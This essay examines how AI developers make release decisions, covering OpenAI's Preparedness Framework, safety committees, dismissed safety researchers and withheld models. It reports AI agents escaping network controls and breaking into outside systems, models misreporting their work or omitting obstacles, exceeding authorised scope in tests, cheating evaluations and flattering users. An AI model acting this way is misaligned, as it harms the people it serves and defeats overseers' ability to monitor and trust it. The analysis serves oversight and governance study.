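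Microsoft's ethicists made the broadest predictions, which are almost impossible to test. If critical thinking has declined since 2023, social media, schools and other chatbots could all have contributed, and nobody can know what would have happened if Microsoft had waited. The published accounts of the ethicists' documents also don't mention the threats or declarations of love that people remember from Sydney. Users in India had complained of similar behaviour months earlier, so Microsoft had learned from a few weeks of real use about a problem its specialists had apparently missed.

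### Why an uneventful launch proves little

A launch can turn out well even when someone took far too large a risk. Executives can fairly point out that Bing and Bard caused no catastrophe, but that alone does not show that the risk was acceptable.

Suppose Ruiz thinks launching Tarn's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while the chief executive thinks 1%. An observer considers them equally likely to be right. Tarn launches, and nothing happens. The chance of a safe launch was 95% if Ruiz was right and 99% if the chief executive was, so the observer's confidence in Ruiz should fall only from 50% to 49%, because 0.95/(0.95 + 0.99) is about 0.49. Tarn would need 54 launches in a row without a disaster, each with the same risk, to bring that confidence below 10%. A disaster on the first launch would raise it from 50% to 83%.

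A disaster is therefore strong evidence about the risk of a rare harm, unlike a safe launch, which reveals very little. If Tarn should accept only risks below 2%, as in the earlier example, launching was right at a 1% risk and wrong at 5%, whatever happened next. By the same reasoning, an executive who accepts a small risk for good reasons and is unlucky should not be blamed for the outcome.

Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. Microsoft's five-turn limit and Google's restricted release of Bard probably prevented some bad conversations. If Google restricted Bard because its reviewers objected to the launch, those reviewers deserve part of the credit for Bard's quiet start.

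There is still a reasonable case for the launches. Both companies kept their models on their own servers and could change them within days. Bing's worst behaviour was embarrassing, visible and fairly easy to limit. Some Google employees argued that public feedback would improve the technology faster, and the experience with Sydney partly supports their argument. People could already use ChatGPT and Bing by the time Google released Bard, so Bard added less risk than the reviewers' list of dangers might suggest. But this defence applies only to harms that a company can notice and correct in time. It would not have helped OpenAI decide whether to release a model that can break into well-defended computers.

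A skipped review is harder to defend on these grounds. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance who testified for Musk, said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. He was answering a hypothetical question based on Molo's version of events, which Murati's testimony partly contradicts. The principle still seems right, because nobody knows before a review whether a model is harmless, and an executive who can avoid review for a safe model can do the same for a dangerous one.

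## Safety committees that advise and leaders who decide

According to Gennai, the reviewers who assessed Bard were supposed to describe its dangers without saying whether Google should launch it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, does make a recommendation. The *Preparedness Framework* explains in Appendix B how much weight that recommendation carries. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest OpenAI has published, although the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

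### From two reports to a decision

The first step in a review is deciding whether the framework applies. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to deploy externally, to agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance, and to significant changes such as publishing a model's weights. In ambiguous cases, the SAG makes the final decision. This power matters because people can avoid a review by arguing that none is needed, as Altman allegedly did with GPT-4 Turbo.

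The SAG then receives a Capabilities Report, which is based mainly on automated tests. Staff decide before testing what score would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, or find that it hasn't and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outsiders, if the automated results are inconclusive.

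If the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report follows. The SAG considers how capable the model is, how someone could use it to cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient.

When the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework doesn't list abandoning the release as a possible recommendation, and it tells the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This approach is sensible if engineers can fix the problem in two weeks. But if the committee thinks no adequate safeguard exists, it has to say so by setting a condition nobody can currently meet, which a hurried executive could mistake for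 a request for more work.

Leadership then makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it and demand reports, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

### Who controls the committee

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew, and the role of chair is meant to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the committee needs, so a divided committee can still produce a single recommendation. Leadership would then need to ask whether anyone disagreed.

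Short terms bring in new people, but they also let leadership remove a critic without dismissing anyone. To take an invented example, suppose a member makes one unwelcome recommendation a year, and each one carries a 20% chance that leadership won't reappoint them. The member has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of still being on the committee after five years, while a member who never objects keeps the seat. Over time, the committee could become more agreeable even if leadership never intended this.

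Appendix B also says that leadership can make decisions without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is sensible because a committee that could block a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto without having to defend it. Leadership may also need to withdraw a dangerous model before the committee can meet.

But the clause isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that reduce risk, so it would also let leadership launch a model before the SAG had reported. That is hard to reconcile with the SAG's responsibility, elsewhere in the framework, for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient before a High model is deployed. OpenAI could avoid the conflict by letting leadership delay or withdraw a model without a SAG recommendation but requiring one before any launch. A deadline for the recommendation, say ten days, would stop the committee from stalling.

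The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but only makes a recommendation, which goes through the same decision process as any other. Leadership can therefore reject the committee's view of a model and also change the standard the committee applies to the next one, subject to the board.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

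These conditions are fairly strict, and the reasoning behind the clause is sound up to a point. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strong safeguards on a second model prevent less harm. But under the clause, the least careful developer sets the minimum standard for the others. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 40% of attacks and Tarn's stop 95%. Tarn could cut its own to 50% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and whether Tarn met it would depend on an estimate that its leadership had a commercial reason to accept. The SAG's advice is most valuable in cases like this, when leadership has a respectable argument for doing what it already wants to do.

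### The 2023 version and the promised rewrite

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, divided power in the same way, and Akash and Mowshowitz criticised it for giving the experts no veto. OpenAI also used it to set up the Preparedness team and to tie both development and deployment to a model's risk level.

The change log in the 2025 version describes its governance changes only as a clarification. The larger changes were to the evidence the SAG receives. OpenAI introduced the two reports and dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had made no practical difference. It also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. A protected model may score badly only because it refuses to answer, so its score is little evidence of what happens when an attacker gets past the refusal. The SAG now sees an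 assessment of each safeguard instead.

The committee now has better evidence, but it reviews fewer kinds of harm. The 2025 version of the framework removed persuasion, so OpenAI handles political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. The framework also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The 2025 version said that OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. But when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, its announcement linked to the existing framework.

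The rewrite doesn't seem to have been published by late November. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify such practices, which may be the same document. Kumari's November article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, still describes the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI could be using a new version internally.

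The delay matters because the 2025 version left the rules for Critical models unfinished. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it didn't define that standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the Astra training and testing that continued in August met new security requirements. Whether that work complied with the framework depends on whether those requirements counted as the missing standard.

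OpenAI then announced on the same day that Astra was Critical, what safeguards a Critical model required, and that it believed Astra's safeguards were good enough. The SAG may have settled the standard privately much earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set the standard before testing Astra against it or chose one it knew Astra could meet.

### Reviews before a model is finished

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a process with reviews at more points. The process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next.

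During research, the model works in a sealed environment with no live internet access. In internal deployment, when employees start using it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Before this step, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. They also replay records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves.

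A review at this point lets experts object before the company has promised the model to customers. It also partly addresses the complaint that a check on public release leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally.

The SAG's place in the new process is less clear. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews the reports for every covered deployment, but OpenAI writes that its determinations in the new process "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's safety committee. "May" could reflect the larger number of decisions, since a committee of senior staff can't examine every minor training run. It could also mean that some important decisions no longer reach the SAG. Only the rewritten framework could show which reading is correct.

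Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the SAG has the final say if staff disagree about publishing it, 日本時事新聞 reported. So although the SAG can't stop a launch, it may be able to tell the public about an incident that would embarrass the people who approved the launch.

Other staff can stop work without consulting the SAG. In August, OpenAI began requiring its safety, security and research teams to act on alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. This reverses the burden of proof at a launch, where the SAG has to persuade leadership that there is a problem.

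An incident a month later suggests that such a rule is hard to follow. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has also described a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but a faster switch would have helped very little if staff took hours to give the instruction.

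### Decision rules at other companies

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was first published in 2023, staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of making the policy work, then made the final decision. They had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some directors, before the company acted on it. This version took effect in May 2025.

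This arrangement gave a safety officer a share in the decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. If the officer and the chief executive both had to agree, the officer effectively had a veto. The arrangement still depended on how willing the officer, as an employee, was to hold out against the chief executive.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its public summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 don't mention the officer's role in decisions, so they don't show whether that role has changed. The summaries do show that the trust has gained influence. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

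Google DeepMind and Microsoft both published frameworks in February 2025. Google's framework required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. Under Microsoft's framework, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, received a recommendation and made the decision. Google has since revised its framework, and Microsoft may have too, so the table is a better guide to the general pattern than to any launch in late 2026.

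| Company and version | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The SAG | Chief executive or delegate | The board |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, with later changes in the last column | Staff who write the reports, and reviewers who comment on them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; since version 3.0, the board and the LTBT must approve a risk report if the decision relies partly on marginal risk |
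| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Senior management and the board, through their ordinary authority |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model and recommend | Executive officers or delegates | Senior management and the board, through their ordinary authority |

At all four companies, technical staff supplied the evidence and senior people inside the company made the decision. None of the companies gave outside experts a general veto. Anthropic differed mainly by including a safety official among the decision-makers and involving a body that didn't work for the chief executive.

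Anthropic has also made one disputed judgement matter less. Its earlier policy required a written case about the risks of a misaligned model once the model crossed a certain threshold in AI research ability. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Applying a safeguard whether or not a model has crossed the threshold removes a reason to pressure the experts who make that judgement.

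### What makes advice hard to ignore

If an adviser fails to persuade an executive, the executive will follow the advice only if rejecting it would have bad consequences for him. A company can make those consequences more serious without giving the adviser a veto.

Tarn could start by having its board appoint Ruiz for a fixed term. If only the board could remove her, the term would protect her as an adviser just as it would if she held a veto. But Tarn's chief executive may stop confiding in her. If leadership sees her as the board's spy, she may hear about a planned launch in May, when an adviser it trusted would have heard in March. So Tarn would also need to give her a right to see the evidence.

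A rule could also require the chief executive, if he rejects Ruiz's recommendation, to write down which of her findings he accepts, which he disputes and on what evidence, and what would make him withdraw the model. This would make a poor reason for launching easier to recognize without hindering an executive who has a good one. The record would also help a careful executive if something went wrong later, because it would show that he had considered the danger.

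OpenAI has part of such a rule. It documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a risk, informed by the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". But the justification can be complete without mentioning that the SAG advised against accepting the risk. OpenAI could require leadership to answer the SAG's objections by adding one sentence to the framework.

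Lawyers may reasonably worry about keeping these written records. A memo that calls a model dangerous is useful to anyone who later sues the company, so staff may learn to raise their worst fears in conversation instead. Some will also write recommendations so vague that no decision could contradict them. A company can discourage this by requiring a recommendation in a fixed form, such as yes, no or not yet, with an estimate of the risk.

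Under the Preparedness Framework, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. This may be the document's most effective check, because OpenAI depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, and a chief executive who overruled the SAG would have to expect them to find out. But employees have to ask for the summary, and it may arrive after the launch.

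OpenAI says that the board's safety committee will have visibility into the process and may require reports, but the framework doesn't say that the committee must learn of each override before launch. Directors who learn of problems only by asking can miss a serious one, as Blue Bell's directors did with listeria. Tarn could require that any decision to reject Ruiz's advice reach the board at least a day before release.

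Disclosing the SAG's recommendations to the public is harder. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but that promise doesn't specifically include the SAG's recommendation. Publishing the recommendations in full could expose weaknesses to attackers, and committee members might soften their advice if they expected it to become public. The company could still publish how many recommendations the SAG made in a year and how many leadership rejected, although a record of no rejections could mean either that leadership always follows the committee's advice or that the committee never objects.

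None of these measures works if advisers fear for their jobs. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of the framework and says it will investigate them. In early 2026, Anthropic updated its policy against retaliation, adding more ways to report violations and a way for employees to ask informally about possible ones. Informal inquiries are useful because employees often don't know whether what they have seen breaks a rule, and they may hesitate to file a formal complaint when they are unsure. But such policies mainly cover reports that the company has broken its own rules, and experts also need protection when they believe a launch is unwise even though it is legal and the rules permit it.

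### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. On October 8 they published a letter to the board's safety committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

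All three had worked on questions that a release decision depends on. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable, so that people can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

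Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. According to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he was told verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

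Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies doing so. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni was arranging commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

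According to the letter, an executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she later asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

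OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They added that the company would be extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

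OpenAI didn't give a more specific reason, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* noted. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is normal, and the details might be sensitive, but it means outsiders can't check the central allegation. They haven't seen the investigation's findings, so they don't know which policies the three allegedly broke, what information was involved or who received it.

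The researchers' explanation is also unproven. Korbak was well placed to know what he had told METR and his managers, but not why the company dismissed him. Balesni's statement that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests is likewise a belief about other people's motives. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have found a real violation and punished it more severely because the people involved had become inconvenient. The best evidence on that point would be how the company treated other employees who had shared similar information, perhaps with an investor or a business partner.

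Wang wrote that the three were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 the company reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, though it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Both had worked on the team studying how to control much more capable AI, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Two episodes don't establish a pattern of retaliation. Safety researchers who work with outsiders handle more secrets in more conversations than most engineers do, so they would face more such accusations even at a company that didn't want to silence them.

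The case bears only indirectly on release decisions, because the letter doesn't describe a release that the three tried to stop or claim that leadership overruled the SAG. An evaluator who has watched a colleague leave under guard, and who doesn't know what he did wrong, may stop calling METR about a worrying result, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is correct.

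Leadership also appoints the letter's recipients, the members of the SAG, so they would be judging a decision defended by the people who appointed them. The board's safety committee is better placed to review that decision. OpenAI could seek approval from that committee, or from an outside investigator who reports to it, before dismissing anyone whose job includes challenging a release. The investigator would see the confidential evidence, and the employee would receive written reasons. If the company feared an ongoing leak, it could cut off the employee's access immediately and decide whether to dismiss them after the review.

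## Releases held back or withdrawn after experts objected

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, although some of its expert testers thought it seemed wrong. The company started withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusual because the company describes advice it rejected and admits that the advisers had noticed something important.

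### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

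Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user do harm. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it had no launch test for sycophancy.

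Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem and were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few subjective complaints. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". It did not name the person who made the decision.

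On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials "overrule" the testers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more sympathetic in his newsletter, Interconnects. He estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release. He also pointed out that odd models are common and that testers can struggle to tell whether a fault is real or imagined. An executive who blocked every model that somebody disliked would therefore release few models.

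But the good ratings were poor evidence against this fault, because people would probably rate a flattering model as highly as a sound one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of updates have such a fault, that testers complain about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones, and that users like 90% of both. After a complaint, the chance that the update is faulty rises from 10% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.135), or about 31%, and good user ratings leave it at 31%. The update is still probably sound, but a 31% chance of a fault seems reason enough to test a change of personality for another week, especially when 500 million people use the product each week.

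OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had launched the update despite testers' doubts and withdrew it only after seeing how the model behaved in public use.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The testers' evidence should therefore carry more weight, but OpenAI didn't give them a veto, so whoever approves the launch still decides whether a complaint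 is serious enough to stop it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, partly because the model was deceptive. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without checking with the user and used outside tools when that could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

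The tradeoff Jain described between persistence and staying within instructions would arise if an agent needed a file and its password didn't work. The agent could stop and ask, or look for another way in. Training that rewards finishing the job may make it more likely to look for another way in. Jain told CBS News that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness" than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up an improvement when it held the model back.

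The Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers". Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI had apparently made it alone. The Associated Press, Jackson and CBS News did not identify the person who made it. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

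Even knowing who made the decision wouldn't settle who held power. If the researchers advised against a launch and Altman agreed at once, the case doesn't show what would have happened if he had disagreed. The GPT-4o update is better evidence because the testers' doubts conflicted with the user data, and OpenAI followed the user data.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is also unclear. Just after shelving it, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that in a test of whether models try to get around warnings, GPT-6.1 Sol tried 23.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, and 17.4% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on this test but much better than its own predecessor, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in some respects. OpenAI may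 have judged each model partly against the one it would replace. That would be reasonable if customers would otherwise keep using the older model, but it is a different standard from a fixed limit on bad behaviour.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

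Perhaps GPT-6.2 was much more honest than the shelved model, or perhaps leadership accepted a fault in November that it had refused to accept in September. We can't tell which from a comparison with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had commercial reasons to launch. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days away from listing its shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

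### Restricted releases of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages, citing the danger of misuse. It published a small version in February and the full model in November. By 2026, companies were also restricting particular abilities and who could use them.

After several weeks' delay, OpenAI offered most of GPT-6 Astra's abilities to paying customers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate how to attack a flaw. OpenAI says that monitoring the model whenever customers have it use tools takes significant computing power.

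Anthropic had been more restrictive in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for the public. It first gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 40 more followed, and by June the programme covered 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Qiaeru's blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the source for these details, also says that a group on the chat service Discord gained access to the model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

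Any Astra customer who gets around the refusals can use the model's hacking skills, whereas someone outside Project Glasswing first has to get access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's approach also kept the public from using Mythos Preview for harmless work. Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic sold Fable 5.1, which is built on the Mythos tier, but reserved its full cyber ability for Glasswing.

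It is hard to tell from a restricted release who prevailed inside the company. If Tarn admits only forty vetted customers, Ruiz may have talked the chief executive out of a general launch, or the chief executive may have talked Ruiz out of blocking the model altogether. Both may also have wanted a limited release from the start.

Restrictions also depend on tests that may be wrong. Before launch, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In late September, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulated tests with the opposite result. Astra went beyond its scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that Astra did this much less often when researchers told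 it that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which might have blocked the attacks in the version customers use. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for a similar fault on the day the institute published its findings, but GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market.

### Which decisions the public hears about

Companies like to announce that they held back a dangerous model, but they rarely publish advice they rejected. Suppose a company's experts object to 20 launches, and leadership follows their advice 5 times and overrides it the other 15. The company publicises 4 of the 5 delays, and only 1 of the 15 overrides leaks. Outsiders then see leadership follow the experts' advice in 4 cases out of 5, when it did so in only 5 out of 20.

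The odds of a delay versus an override, as outsiders see them, are the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely delays are to become public. Here the true odds are 1 to 3. Delays become public 80% of the time and overrides about 6.7% of the time, so delays are about 12 times as likely to become public, and the odds appear to be 4 to 1. Outsiders could correct for this if they knew this factor of 12, but they have no way to measure it.

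Some selection also runs in the other direction. Journalists and lawyers look for ignored warnings, which is largely how the public learned about the disputed launches of 2022 and 2023. The most successful objections may never become public. If Ruiz reports a fault on Monday and engineers fix it by Wednesday, Tarn launches on time and has nothing to announce. Leadership may also never propose a launch that it expects the safety team to fight. The overall bias could therefore run either way, so combining these cases with the earlier ones wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how often experts prevail.

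OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is valuable because it includes rejected advice that makes the company look bad. But OpenAI disclosed this advice after users had complained, and it thanked "everyone who's spoken up" in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the testers had been wrong and the update had gone well, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention their doubts. Overrides are probably more likely to become public when the experts were right, which makes expert advice look better than it is.

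### Other reasons for restraint

OpenAI had another reason to hold back GPT-6.1. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Australia's public health insurance system in summer 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI said its decision on GPT-6.1 was separate from the training pause it had announced days earlier. But launching a model that exceeded its authorisation would have been awkward while the company was still investigating others that had done so.

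An earlier release suggests that these incidents mattered. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor and sometimes lied to them. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks, it did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. METR found that the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI published these findings before the Hugging Face attack became public, then launched the model. GPT-6.1's faults may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have begun taking such faults more seriously after the attack. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without GPT-6.1's test results.

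Companies may also delay or limit some releases in response to government pressure more than their own experts' advice. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, AI executives were due at the White House the next day, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general was suing the company. He also asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. In August, OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Before that, only users approved by the White House could try the preview of GPT-5.6, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-5.6*.

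Jackson expected some people to dismiss the GPT-6.1 decision as a way to excite investors, which critics had also suspected of GPT-2. He pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of danger and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, which makes the publicity theory less convincing. But OpenAI could still have wanted a better reputation with regulators and cautious business customers, who have more reason to trust a company that sometimes refuses to sell a model.

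OpenAI may also have lost little by holding back GPT-6.1, because it planned to reuse the base model, the underlying system before its final training, in later versions. Early in September, a LessWrong post titled *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* had claimed that GPT-6.1 could largely be trained within a week. If that was right, OpenAI lost some sales and some pride before its developer conference, but not years of work. Meta's delay of its Muse model raises a similar question about how much the company stood to lose. The GPT-6.1 decision is decent evidence that safety findings can outweigh a modest commercial loss, but not that they would outweigh a year without a new flagship while a competitor took the customers.

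### The record an outsider would need

To find out how often experts prevail, an outsider would need to know what the experts recommended, what the company decided, and the reasons for any difference. OpenAI's public statements give only some of this information for its best-known cases.

| Model | Recommendation | Decision | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some testers voiced doubts; OpenAI described no formal recommendation | Launch, then withdrawal | Users liked the update and its test scores were good |
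| GPT-6 Astra | Not mentioned in the announcement that it was safe to release | Release with limits | Unknown, as is whether there was a difference |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers voiced concerns; their exact advice is unknown | No release | Apparently none |

The company would have to date each recommendation and finalize its wording before leadership decided, or someone could rewrite the advice to match the decision. The record would also have to include launches that nobody opposed. Otherwise, outsiders wouldn't know whether experts had objected to 3 launches out of 5 or 3 out of 100.

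Some of the evidence might help attackers, so the company could remove technical details and wait six months before publishing it. That would be too late to affect that launch, but it would still show how the company usually treats advice. For GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, the record should include both models' results on the same honesty tests. It should also show whether the researchers who objected in September still objected in November and, if they did, why OpenAI launched anyway.

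## Founders who hold the final say

Safety staff and directors have little power over a release if the company's founder can overrule both. Founder control, meaning a founder's ability to overrule the board, can come from voting shares, executive office, or the loyalty of staff and investors. A founder may have one of these without the others.

### Votes and office

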